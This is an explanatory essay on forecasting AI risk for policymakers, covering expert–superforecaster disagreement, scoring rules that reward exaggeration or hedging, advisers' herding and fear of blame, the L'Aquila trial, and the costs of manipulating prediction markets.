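The two groups disagreed about how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20% over the two months, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. By the end, both groups could explain each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of their disagreement.

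The participants and researchers suggested about 250 "cruxes", events that would change people's minds about the catastrophe. They turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030. Participants estimated the chance of each event and the chance of catastrophe if it happened. The researchers then calculated what each person should think if it didn't happen, using the rule that today's forecast must equal the average of the possible later forecasts, weighted by how likely each is. For example, suppose someone gives the catastrophe a 20% chance and a crux a 35% chance, and would raise their forecast of catastrophe to 28% if the crux happened. Their forecast should then fall to about 15.7% if it doesn't, since 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% is about 20%.

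Here are some of the median answers. Because each is a separate median, the numbers in a row don't have to satisfy that rule.

| Event by 2030 | Worried group: chance of event | Their risk of catastrophe if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of event | Their risk of catastrophe if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
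| Major powers go to war | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Leading AI safety researchers change their minds | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their minds | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| AI solves novel maths problems | 10% | 20% / 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.1% |

The first question was one of the best at narrowing the disagreement, but the researchers expected its answer to reduce the gap between a typical pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The sceptics thought the event very unlikely, so they didn't expect to learn much from it. If it did happen, their median forecast would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. The gap in percentage points would still be large, but the sceptics might support a precaution they would have rejected before.

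Both groups thought the event in the last row was unlikely by 2030, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude has since solved a novel maths problem in any ordinary sense. Neither group had thought such a result would change their view of catastrophe much. Anyone who predicted the mathematics well deserves credit, but by the participants' own reckoning, that success is almost no evidence of who is right about extinction.

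Each group also said it would learn a lot if people it trusted changed their minds. That may be reasonable, since those people would probably have seen new evidence. But if everyone waits for trusted colleagues to change their minds first, the whole group can keep its current view.

Part of the difficulty was mathematical, because a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate above 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Participants may also have imagined different events when they read the same question. If an AI "resists being shut down", a worried person may picture it defying a government, while a sceptic pictures a minor fault that technically meets the definition. The researchers asked about one event at a time, so several surprises together might have closed more of the gap.

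The groups disagreed much less about the longer term. The worried group put the chance of AI outperforming people in more than 95% of economically important areas by 2100 at 88%, and the sceptics put it at 90%. They put the chance of AI causing a very bad outcome within a thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction, at 40% and 30% respectively. But the median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. A record of forecasting AI's abilities could help show who is right about the speed of change, but it would be much less useful for judging whether capable systems will develop dangerous goals or how well society will respond.

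This was a small study of people chosen because they disagreed. Open Philanthropy funded it and recommended many of the worried participants. The lack of movement in participants' views is not unusual, though. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had done joint research with their opponents, only about 34% reported that anyone's beliefs had changed, and 41% said it was complicated.

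The institute's conditional trees project, published in 2024, tried to find better questions by interviewing 21 AI experts and three superforecasters. Interviewers asked which event in the next few years would most change the person's view of the risk, then what would matter most after that if the event happened. The answers form a branching diagram with a probability at each branch. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much they would learn from the questions. By their estimates, those resolving by 2030 were on average about nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. That is a large improvement on what officials could find online, but it is based on how much the superforecasters said they would update. Nobody yet knows whether they will do so when the questions resolve, or whether people who forecast these questions well are also right about catastrophe.

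### Predicting another group's answer

Reciprocal scoring lets organisers score forecasts straight away, even on a question about 2100. They divide good forecasters into separate teams and reward each person for getting close to the other team's median answer. If you expect the other team to look hard for the truth, the best way to predict their answer is to estimate the truth yourself.

But people could also agree on a bad answer. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of three people who win a prize if they all give the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could do no research and all say zero, do a quick search and all say 100 million, or build a careful model and all say 500 million. Nobody gains by being the only one to change, so the group could settle on any of these answers. If everyone knows that one of the three always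 does the careful work, and they expect careful work to lead to the same number, the other two have to do it as well to win the prize.

The researchers tested the method on ten questions that did resolve, on topics such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases at the end of June 2021. They randomly assigned 1,284 members of the public to three groups. One group competed for $100 prizes for accuracy, and another for giving the forecasts closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the third, the prizes went to people drawn at random. The table shows median errors on a standardised scale, on which more negative numbers are better.

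| Group | Error in central forecast | Error across the full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Not scored | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored on closeness to superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Scored on outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters, scored on outcomes | −0.87 | −0.82 |

People did about as well predicting the superforecasters as predicting the events, but they were slightly worse at judging the range of possible outcomes. Both scored groups were more accurate than the unscored one. This is some of the most direct evidence that expecting a score makes people more accurate, because people were randomly assigned to expect one or not, though the prize money may have mattered more than the score. It isn't evidence of updating, since each person forecast only once.

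In a second study, two teams of a dozen top forecasters predicted American COVID-19 deaths under 11 policies and two combinations of policies. The teams' answers converged, and the researchers judged that the resulting ranking of policies held up well in hindsight. This is weaker evidence than the first study provides, because nobody can observe how many people would have died under policies the government didn't adopt.

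AI risk is a harder test than either. The COVID-19 forecasters could look up infection rates and earlier epidemics, so extra work probably brought them closer to the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that extra work does the same for AI extinction. They also point out that the 2022 tournament's medians are now public, so someone who wants to match other forecasters can start from those and barely adjust them. And if superforecasters have to predict other superforecasters' estimates, while AI experts predict other experts' estimates, everyone can score perfectly even if the two groups' estimates still differ by a factor of eight.

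The method also penalises people for using knowledge that others lack. The researchers propose using large teams to address this. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. Large teams wouldn't solve the problem for confidential test results from an unreleased AI model. An employee who had seen the results would score best by forecasting as if they hadn't, and so would withhold the information the government most needed. In their 2022 paper on existential risk, Karger and colleagues acknowledged that the gains from such methods might be modest and limited to the next one to five years.

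### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Suppose an adviser says there is a 20% chance of an AI-powered attack on the power grid within two years, and a rival says 2%. The government believes the first adviser and strengthens the grid's defences, and no attack comes. The first adviser's Brier score is 0.04 and the rival's is 0.0004, so the warning looks like a false alarm even if it prevented the attack.

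One of the sceptics in the roots-of-disagreement project gave the millennium bug as an example of a feared disaster that had little basis in reality. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing computers before 2000, and few systems failed. Some countries that did much less, such as Italy, also had few serious failures, so the fears were probably somewhat exaggerated. Without that comparison, it would be very hard to tell a false alarm from a successful warning. There may be no such comparison for AI, because a dangerous model built in one country could do harm everywhere.

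Warnings about AI may have already changed forecasts in this way. Six of the worried participants in the same project lowered their estimates of catastrophe, and three said this was because policymakers and the public had begun to take the risk seriously. If warnings from people like them helped cause that reaction, those warnings also made their earlier forecasts look too high.

An adviser can avoid this problem by giving a conditional forecast, such as a 20% chance of an attack if the government does nothing and 4% if it strengthens the grid. Sarma and colleagues recommend building forecasts around such questions, so that officials can see how a choice might change the outcome. But if the government strengthens the grid, only the 4% forecast can be scored, because no one can observe what would have happened otherwise. The adviser's central claim, that strengthening the grid cuts the risk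 by 16 percentage points, therefore remains untested.

The condition can also fail without anyone intending it to. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. Their forecasts assume that governments and organisations add no new measures aimed at AI risks. If any are added and the catastrophes don't happen, the experts can fairly say their forecasts no longer apply.

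Two conditional forecasts might mislead a minister about whether a policy works, even if both could be scored. Karger and Monrad's paper on reciprocal scoring gives the example of mask mandates. Governments are more likely to impose them in severe outbreaks, so a forecaster could expect more deaths with a mandate than without one and still believe that masks save lives.

The same could happen with a law on AI. Suppose there is a 20% chance that dangerous systems appear. If they do, a government passes a licensing law 80% of the time, and otherwise it passes one 10% of the time. Only dangerous systems can cause a disaster, and the law cuts the chance of one from 10% to 5% if they appear. A perfect forecaster would then give a 3.3% chance of disaster if the law passes and 0.5% if it doesn't. A minister who compared the two numbers would conclude that the law makes disaster six times as likely.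 Prices of conditional contracts can mislead in the same way.

The researchers propose asking what would happen if the government adopted the policy immediately and nothing else changed at first. Adoption then can't be a sign of danger, so the difference between this forecast and the ordinary one estimates the policy's effect. But nobody can check the answer unless the government does adopt the policy at that moment, and even then nobody sees what would have happened without it. An adviser who wants a safeguard can therefore claim that the risk without it is 60% instead of 20%, and if the government agrees to the safeguard, the exaggeration will never count against the adviser's score.

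## How do scores and blame distort the advice people give?

Suppose a government will hire whichever of two AI policy advisers gets the better Brier score on one question, and both believe the event has a 70% chance of happening. If both say 70%, they tie, and each has an even chance of the job. If one says 71%, she wins whenever the event happens, so her chance rises to 70%. Her rival can answer with 72%, and this can go on until both tell the government that the event is certain, though each still thinks there is a 30% chance it won't happen. Neither can then gain by changing, because an adviser who says less than 100% wins only if the event doesn't happen, which reduces her chance of the job from 50% to 30%.

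The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so both advisers would still get their best expected score by saying 70%. But the job goes to whoever scores better, and an adviser can improve her chance of winning by giving a forecast that makes her expected score worse.

### Contests that reward exaggeration

Advisers who disagree have the same problem. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give the example of two forecasters, one who believes an event is 80% likely and another who believes it is 90% likely. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 91% instead, she wins if it does happen, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

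Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, showed that people who want to beat a rival as well as get a good score should typically push their forecasts towards 0% or 100%. This makes well-calibrated people look overconfident. An official could correct for this only by knowing how much each forecaster cares about winning.

At least one winner has described planning an entry this way. In 2017, Andrew Landgraf won a contest to predict American college basketball results on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. He modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a top-five finish.

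Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a contest with 35 forecasters and ten questions. The group most likely to reach the top five was skilled forecasters who took their forecast closest to 50% and randomly changed it to 0% or 100%. Equally skilled forecasters who answered honestly did worst, behind even a much less skilled group.

A forecaster who is already ahead has the opposite incentive. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) recalls leading a football forecasting contest in his university's mathematics department with a few games left. To protect his lead, he gave probabilities that were more cautious than his actual beliefs. They turned out to be almost the same as the bookmakers' odds, which the colleague in second place had been copying all along.

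Adding more questions doesn't always remove this incentive. Suppose an adviser knows that each of ten events has a 90% chance of happening, and her only rival says 50% every time. If she says 90%, she wins when at least eight events happen and ties when seven do, so she has about a 96% chance of winning. If she says 70%, she needs one fewer event to happen, and her chance rises to about 99%. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, proved that a clear leader can gain from hedging like this however many questions there are. They also found that two contestants will stay roughly honest if both think they could win and neither can predict the other's answers well. Those conditions may hold in many real tournaments, but a government that consults one outstanding forecaster alongside several weak ones should expect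 the outstanding forecaster's advice to be too cautious.

Thresholds distort forecasts too. MacKay points out that a bonus for a good Brier score has to be proportional to the score, because a bonus for passing a threshold encourages people just below it to gamble. The title of superforecaster, which went to the top 2%, creates such a threshold, as does a rule that an expert panel will reappoint only the more accurate half of its members.

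### Why the best forecaster may not win

Even if everyone is honest, the winner of a large contest may not be one of the best forecasters. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments with 300 contestants and 100 questions. The best contestants knew the true probabilities almost exactly, while the worst were typically off by about 30 percentage points. The most accurate contestants never won, and the winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate.

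This happens even though the more accurate contestant usually wins when there are only two. In the same model, someone whose typical error is 10 points wins 78% of the time against someone whose typical error is 15 points. But the best contestants all give nearly the same answers, so they get nearly the same score. Less accurate contestants get a wide range of scores, and with enough of them, someone gets lucky and outscores the best.

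Suppose all 100 events have a true chance of 50%. A perfect forecaster says 50% every time and scores exactly 25 in total, where lower is better. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random for each event has an expected score of 26, but has about a 15% chance of beating 25. If 20 such people enter the contest, there is about a 96% chance that at least one of them beats the perfect forecaster.

Aldous's result depends on some contestants being extremely accurate. When he gave everyone larger errors, from 15 to 45 points, the better forecasters won more often, though still less often than one might expect. He also assumed people's errors were unrelated, whereas real forecasters read the same news. The first superforecasters kept their lead the following year, so a tournament can find a group of skilled people even if it is a poor way to find the best one. A government choosing advisers this way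 should therefore pick several high scorers and test them again on new questions.

### Lotteries and better benchmarks

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest with a single prize can always make honesty strictly the best policy unless chance plays some part in choosing the winner. Their solution is a lottery in which better forecasts earn a better chance of the prize. With *n* forecasters and one question, each person's chance of winning is:

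1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (own score − average score of the others)

The score is 1 minus the squared error, so higher is better. If the two advisers who think the event is 70% likely both say so, each has a 50% chance of winning. An adviser who says 100% instead has a 54.5% chance if the event happens and a 24.5% chance if it doesn't. Given her 70% belief, her average chance falls to 45.5%, so she has no reason to exaggerate.

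However, this formula often gives the prize to someone other than the best forecaster. Nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/*n*, so the best of 100 forecasters would have at most a 2% chance. In a second version, organisers run a separate lottery for each question and give the prize to whoever wins the most. As the number of questions grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win. But this version relies on the questions being unrelated, and many questions about AI are closely related. For example, the four AI results that surprised forecasters in the 2022 tournament all came from the same improvement in language models.

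According to *WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025), these lotteries also need many more questions than an ordinary contest. Another design, which adds random noise to the total scores, needs fewer questions but makes people only approximately honest. As far as Srinivasan and colleagues knew, nobody had used either method in a meaningful competition. A minister might also struggle to explain why the adviser with the best record lost the lottery.

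Their own proposal, WOMAC (short for "wisdom of the most accurate crowd"), uses no lottery. It scores each forecast against the forecasts of the most accurate other contestants instead of against what happened:

1. Leave out the person and the question to be scored.
2. Find the other contestants who did best on the remaining questions.
3. Average their forecasts on the question that was left out.
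4. Score the person on how close they came to that average.

Suppose an event has a true chance of 5%, a good forecaster says 6%, and the event happens. Her ordinary Brier score is 0.88, which is terrible. WOMAC instead compares her forecast with the average forecast of the best other contestants. If that average is 4%, her WOMAC score is 0.0004. Scoring this way removes much of the luck that lets weaker contestants win. In data from two real tournaments, of 50 and 58 questions, people's WOMAC scores predicted their accuracy on new questions better than ordinary scores did.

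It is less certain that WOMAC makes people honest. Srinivasan and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, people do best by reporting honestly if organisers score them against the true probabilities, which nobody knows. They did not prove this for WOMAC, and old tournament data can't show how people would behave under new rules. They think contestants have little reason to guess what others will say, because the benchmark comes from people with a record of accuracy. But, as with reciprocal scoring, an adviser with confidential information could lose points for using it.

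### When advisers herd and when they stand out

Most AI policy advisers never enter a tournament, but they want officials to think they are well informed. Economists have found that this desire can distort advice even when no prize is at stake.

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, modelled managers who make investment decisions one after another and care about their reputations. Able managers see parts of the same truth, while less able ones see unrelated noise, so agreeing with a colleague suggests ability. If both managers are wrong, people may conclude that the outcome was hard to foresee. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, calls this sharing the blame. The second manager may therefore ignore good private information and copy the first. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers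 can herd in this model even if able ones don't see parts of the same truth.

If AI policy advisers behave like this, a minister who hears the same view from ten of them may be hearing the evidence of only one or two. Asking for their forecasts before they hear each other's would help, but it wouldn't remove the problem, because advisers already know the conventional view.

*Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen, 2013) explains how the conventional view affects even an adviser working alone. Suppose people generally expect some AI milestone in 2040, and an adviser has private evidence that points to 2030. If she considers the two equally reliable, her honest forecast is 2035. An official who knows how she reasons can infer from that forecast that her private evidence pointed to 2030.

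But she expects the truth to be nearer 2035, which would make her private evidence look about five years out. She would seem better informed if the official thought her evidence had pointed to 2035, and she can give that impression by forecasting a date halfway between 2035 and 2040. She therefore moves her forecast towards the conventional view to get credit for accurate private evidence, although she believes the milestone will come sooner.

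Officials may learn to expect this and stop taking her dates at face value. In the version of the model where only reputation matters, she can then credibly tell them that the milestone will come sooner than most people expect, but not how much sooner.

Contests have the opposite effect. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2004), in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*, found that forecasts are too spread out when the winner takes everything. Forecasters who are right along with everyone else have to share the credit, so they gain by emphasising what makes their views different. Marinovic and colleagues describe a contest model with a very large number of forecasters, in which the adviser in the example would say about 2034. With the same evidence, she could therefore give dates more than three years apart, depending on whether she wanted to look reliable or to win.

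Studies of financial analysts have found both herding and its opposite. Several found that less experienced analysts stay closer to the consensus, perhaps because they still have a reputation to earn, and that analysts herd more when forecasting further ahead. Two studies from 2006 found instead that analysts gave too much weight to their own information. *Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory experiment by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, found that people whose reputation was at stake were more truthful when the outcome was more uncertain and when their evaluators assumed they were honest.

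Both pressures could affect advice about AI. A commentator gains attention by being the only one to predict a breakthrough, while a member of an official panel may suffer more from being the only one who is wrong. Marinovic and colleagues suggest comparing anonymous forecasts with named ones to detect such behaviour, and a government could ask its own advisers for both kinds.

### Looking accurate without being useful

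The easiest way to get a good Brier score is to answer easy questions. Suppose an adviser has an average score of 0.09, where lower is better. If the true chance of an event is 30% and she says so, her expected score is 0.21, so answering makes her average worse in expectation even though her forecast is perfect. If she says 50%, her average gets worse whatever happens. Sempere and Lawsen show that, to protect her average, she should skip every question with a true chance between 10% and 90%. These are often the questions a minister most needs help with.

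Scoring people against the crowd on the same question gives them less reason to skip hard questions, but it can discourage small corrections or reward copying. If the crowd says 5% and an adviser knows that the true chance is zero, correcting the crowd improves on its score by only 0.0025. An adviser who usually beats the crowd by more than that will lower their average margin by answering. If the platform adds up points instead of averaging them, people benefit from answering every question, even by copying. Sempere and Lawsen report that one of them, then a top-50 forecaster on Metaculus, thought that someone could reach the site's top 100 within months by entering the crowd's median on every question.

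Copied forecasts also make the crowd slower to respond to news, because people who copy without thinking rarely update their forecasts. An official could mistake 50 copies of an old forecast for 50 independent opinions.

Scores can also reward waiting, because questions usually get easier as their deadlines approach. An adviser who waits until the answer is nearly obvious will look skilled, although the advice may come too late to use. Many platforms discourage waiting by giving more credit to people who forecast for more of the time a question is open. But Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, and Foretell, the predecessor of RAND's platform, used a version of this rule that rewarded false alarms.

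The flaw affected questions that could end early. Sempere and Lawsen give the example of an event with a 10% chance of happening within two weeks. If it doesn't happen by then, the question stays open for a year and resolves as "no". The forecast for those two weeks counts for the whole score if the event happens but only 2/52 of it if it doesn't, so overestimating the risk lowers the score very little when the event doesn't happen. A forecaster who believes the chance is 10% gets the best expected score by forecasting 74% for the first two weeks and 0% after that.

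A forecaster in Foretell's top 1% described a similar calculation about whether the US government would bring an antitrust case against Apple, Amazon or Facebook within four years. He wrote that he would get a lot of points if the answer was yes, and that by the time it could be no, he probably wouldn't care about his Foretell score. Questions about whether an AI company will have a serious accident by some date can also resolve yes early, but can resolve no only once the date has passed.

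The flaw also affects some of the evidence from the IARPA tournament. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had pointed out the problem to IARPA during the contest, but other participants voted against correcting it. Some of the apparent benefit of extremizing forecasts may therefore have come from the scoring rule, though Sempere and Lawsen think this effect was small. The platform that superforecasters now use has a proper rule. A simple fix is to weight each day by its share of the question's planned life instead of its actual life.

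Competition also gives people a reason to withhold what they know. After the first round of a Metaculus tournament on AI progress with $50,000 in prizes drew few comments, the organisers required each participant to write at least three. One top-ten forecaster said he had commented less over time because it was better for him not to share. Eight of the site's top ten commented on 16% or fewer of the questions they answered. But competition doesn't always stop people from sharing, and forecasters on RAND's platform explained about nine in ten of their forecasts. Paying a group for its combined accuracy would give its members a reason to share, but officials would learn less about each member.

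An adviser can also be vague on purpose to avoid a bad score. The Canadian intelligence analysts' Brier score looked better because it left out their vaguest forecasts. There is no sign that they were vague to protect their scores, which they didn't regularly see.

Even when a forecast is precise, its author can still argue about the result. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet that AI would be able to draw several complicated scenes correctly by June 2025. Three months later he announced that he had won, but readers disputed whether the pictures matched the descriptions, and he withdrew the claim, though he eventually won the bet. Both sides could disagree honestly, and an adviser whose job depends on the ruling has a much stronger reason than Alexander did to interpret the question in their own favor.

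### Blame for the last mistake

Governments seldom score their advisers, but they do blame them after disasters. Tetlock and Mellers call the result "accountability ping-pong" in their 2011 article *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*. Critics attack intelligence agencies for missing a threat, the agencies become quicker to raise the alarm, and critics then attack them for warning of a threat that wasn't there.

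US intelligence agencies had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and they failed to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001. In October 2002 they wrongly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. When they concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped work on nuclear weapons in 2003, some critics accused them of overcorrecting for Iraq. It is hard to know how much fear of blame affected any of these judgements, because the evidence was different each time.

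An agency can reduce one kind of error by making more of the other. In this invented example, an agency assesses 100 possible threats, of which 10 are real. It tells real threats from false ones about equally well in both rows.

| Policy | Real threats it warns about | Real threats it misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn only on strong evidence | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Warn on weaker evidence | 8 | 2 | 21 |

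An agency that moves from the first row to the second after a disaster will seem to have learned from its mistake, because it now misses far fewer threats. If it moves back after several false alarms, it can seem to have learned again. Neither change means that its analysts have become better at judging evidence. Tetlock and Mellers want governments to measure the accuracy of an agency's probabilities separately from deciding which kind of error is worse. An agency could then report a 20% probability both before and after a scandal, and politicians would decide whether that was high enough to act on.

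### The L'Aquila trial

Legal penalties can put much more pressure on advisers than public criticism. In early 2009, small tremors shook the Italian city of L'Aquila for months. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician who had been predicting earthquakes from measurements of radon gas, warned of one in Sulmona, about 50 kilometres away. When it didn't come, the authorities reported him for spreading alarm.

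On 31 March, six scientists and engineers met officials in L'Aquila to assess the risk. Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's civil protection department, told a television interviewer that scientists saw no danger because the tremors were releasing energy. Seismologists do not accept that reasoning. Six days later an earthquake killed more than 300 people. Some victims' relatives said their families would normally have gone outside after a strong tremor but had stayed indoors because of the reassurance.

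In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and the six experts of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The court blamed them for assessing the risk superficially and giving false reassurance, but newspapers around the world reported that Italy had jailed scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. None of the seven went to prison while they appealed. An appeal court acquitted the six experts in November 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later.

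The final rulings held the official who had publicly reassured people legally responsible, not the experts who had judged the risk. The legal danger to advisers was therefore narrower than the first verdict had suggested, but they did not learn this for more than two years. The head of the national risk commission and several colleagues resigned within days of the first convictions. In January 2013, after an earthquake in Garfagnana, Tuscany, the authorities warned of possible further shocks, and thousands of people spent a night out of their homes. No major earthquake followed. Fear of prosecution may have made officials quicker to pass on the warning, although they might have done the same without the trial.

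Suppose a swarm of small tremors means a 1 in 1,000 chance of a deadly earthquake in the coming week. A seismologist who says a disaster is unlikely is right, but will look negligent about once in every thousand such weeks. If the law punishes only mistaken reassurance, the safest course for the seismologist is to warn every time or say nothing. Residents who hear 999 false alarms for every real one will probably stop listening. The seismologist could instead give the probability and let officials decide, but someone still has to explain to the public what 1 in 1,000 means.

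### Unequal penalties for an AI adviser

An AI policy adviser also has to consider two possible mistakes. If she dismisses a risk and a disaster follows, an inquiry may blame her. If she warns of a disaster that doesn't happen, she may lose credibility, and companies may blame her for unnecessary rules.

Suppose the penalty for each mistake grows with the square of her error, as in the Brier score, but one kind of mistake carries a larger penalty than the other. She then minimizes her expected penalty by reporting her real odds multiplied by the ratio of the two penalties for errors of the same size. If she believes the chance of a disaster is 10%, her real odds are 1 to 9.

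| How the penalties compare | What an adviser who believes 10% should say |
|---|---|
| Equal | 10% |
| Missing a disaster costs nine times as much | 50% |
| A false alarm costs four times as much | 3% |

Two advisers who both believe the risk is 10% could therefore tell a minister 50% and 3%. The first might work for a safety institute that expects to be blamed for any disaster, and the second for a company or economics ministry where false alarms are more embarrassing. If the minister knew each adviser's ratio of penalties, they could work back to 10% in both cases. But the ratio depends on private worries about jobs, colleagues and reputation, and the advisers themselves may not realise how much these worries affect them.

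A score can punish missed events more heavily than false alarms and still reward honest forecasts. MacKay describes a proper score designed for rare events such as earthquakes. The forecaster receives 1 point minus the stated probability and, if the event happens, loses points equal to minus the natural logarithm of that probability. Someone who says one in a million gives up almost nothing at first, but loses about 14 points if an earthquake comes. Someone who says 10% gives up 0.1 points and loses a further 2.3 if it comes. An adviser who believes the probability is 10% does best by saying 10%, with an expected score of 0.67, compared with 0.43 for saying 50% and 0.53 for saying 1%.

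A government could use a score like this to set an adviser's fee, but the fee would have to matter more to the adviser than everything else that depends on the forecast. Sempere and Lawsen make a similar point about forecasting platforms, where the reputation from a high rank can matter more than the prize money. Few advisers would accept a contract that could leave them owing 14 times their fee, and even that risk may worry them less than a public inquiry.

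The penalties are also likely to change after the first serious AI disaster. Until then, advisers are regularly penalised for warning too much, while the penalty for missing a disaster remains hypothetical. Afterwards, politicians would look for people who had failed to warn them, and the remaining advisers would notice. They would probably raise their forecasts of further disasters, partly because the first one was evidence about the risk and partly to protect themselves. A minister could separate these two reasons more easily if advisers had already written down how much such an event should change their forecasts.

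## Can prediction markets be manipulated or exploited by insiders?

Prediction markets discourage exaggeration because anyone who pushes a price away from the truth can expect to lose money. But a company or an official might gain far more from a misleading price than they lose by creating it. Some people also bet already knowing the outcome, and a few of them can change the outcome themselves.

### What it costs to move a price

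The economist Robin Hanson, who worked on the Pentagon's cancelled 2003 market, invented the logarithmic market scoring rule that the intelligence agencies' play-money market used. The rule has a liquidity parameter, *b*, which sets how much money it takes to move the price. Someone who buys contracts until the price rises from *p* to *r* pays:

cost = *b* × ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*))

Suppose traders can bet on whether a government will pass a law next year to license AI models. The price is 10%, which is also the true chance, and *b* is $1,000. A company that wants the law to look more likely can push the price to 30% by buying 1,350 contracts for $251. If the law passes, the contracts pay $1,350, a profit of $1,099. If it doesn't, the company loses its $251. Its average loss is 0.9 × $251 − 0.1 × $1,099, or about $116.

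| Price pushed from 10% to | Paid up front | Average loss if 10% was right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $118 | $37 |
| 30% | $251 | $116 |
| 50% | $588 | $368 |
| 90% | $2,197 | $1,758 |

These sums are trivial for a company that employs lobbyists. They grow in proportion to *b*, so with *b* at $100,000, pushing the market to 30% would cost about $25,100, and the manipulator would lose about $11,600 on average. But the market's sponsor has to cover the traders' net winnings. On a yes-or-no question that starts at 50%, the sponsor can lose up to *b* × ln 2, which is $693 when *b* is $1,000 and about $69,300 when it is $100,000. A government that wants to make its market harder to distort therefore has to risk more public money on each question.

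The rule suits small markets for specialists. In the pilot markets described in *Joint-outcome prediction markets for climate risks*, meteorologists and climate scientists quickly learned to trade this way. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026) reports that the two big commercial exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, instead use order books, which match buyers with sellers. The cost of moving a price there depends on how many offers are waiting. If people are offering only 500 contracts between 10 and 30 cents, at an average of 20 cents, a trader can buy them all for $100.

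Keeping a price wrong costs more than moving it once. If other traders pushed the licensing market back to 10% every day, a company that wanted to keep it at 30% for the 90 days before a vote would lose about $10,500 on average. But a company that needs the price to be wrong only while someone prepares a minister's briefing may have to pay just once.

### Whether other traders push back

Hanson and Ryan Oprea argued in 2009 that a manipulator can make a market more accurate. The company's average loss of $116 is an average gain of $116 for whoever trades against it, so manipulation raises the reward for working out the true probability. Traders who know which way the manipulator is pushing the price can correct for it. If they don't know, the manipulator is like someone betting at random, and the manipulator's losses fund other traders' research.

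Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter tested manipulation in a laboratory experiment published in 2006. They gave half the traders in some markets a bonus for raising the price. The other traders knew that some people had this incentive and adjusted their offers to allow for it. Prices were about as accurate as in markets without manipulators.

This argument assumes that the reward is worth the effort. Few people would spend a day reading draft laws for an expected $116 that they might wait years to receive. Pushing the price back from 30% to 10% means spending $1,099 on contracts that pay out if the law fails. If the question took four years to resolve, an expected profit of $116 would be a return of about 2.5% a year, which is less than many savings accounts pay. Traders should therefore correct prices much better in large markets on events a few weeks away than in small markets on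 AI policy in 2030.

A field experiment that Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi reported in 2025 supports this. They made random trades in 817 markets on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, and recorded prices every hour. The effects faded but were still visible 60 days later. Because the trades were random, they contained no information that could have justified a lasting change in price. Markets recovered better if they had more traders, more trading, or an outside source of probabilities to compare with the price. A new market on AI regulation would probably have none of these. Traders using real money have more reason to correct a mistake, though, so the Manifold results may exaggerate the problem.

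Evidence from a real-money exchange is more reassuring. Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, used the fact that people who win a bet on Polymarket tend to bet much of their winnings on the same subjects as before. If the original odds were fair, winning was luck, so the winnings add money to some markets more or less at random. Decker found that in the short run this extra money changed neither the prices nor their accuracy. Uninformed bets seem to do little harm in busy markets. But these traders weren't trying to move a price, and a manipulator would choose a market and a time with little trading.

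Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, simulated what happens when a very rich trader is also wrong. The simulated traders bet on an election, and in each round they received an imprecise signal of the true state of public opinion. They then updated their beliefs:

new belief = *s* × old belief + (1 − *s*) × signal

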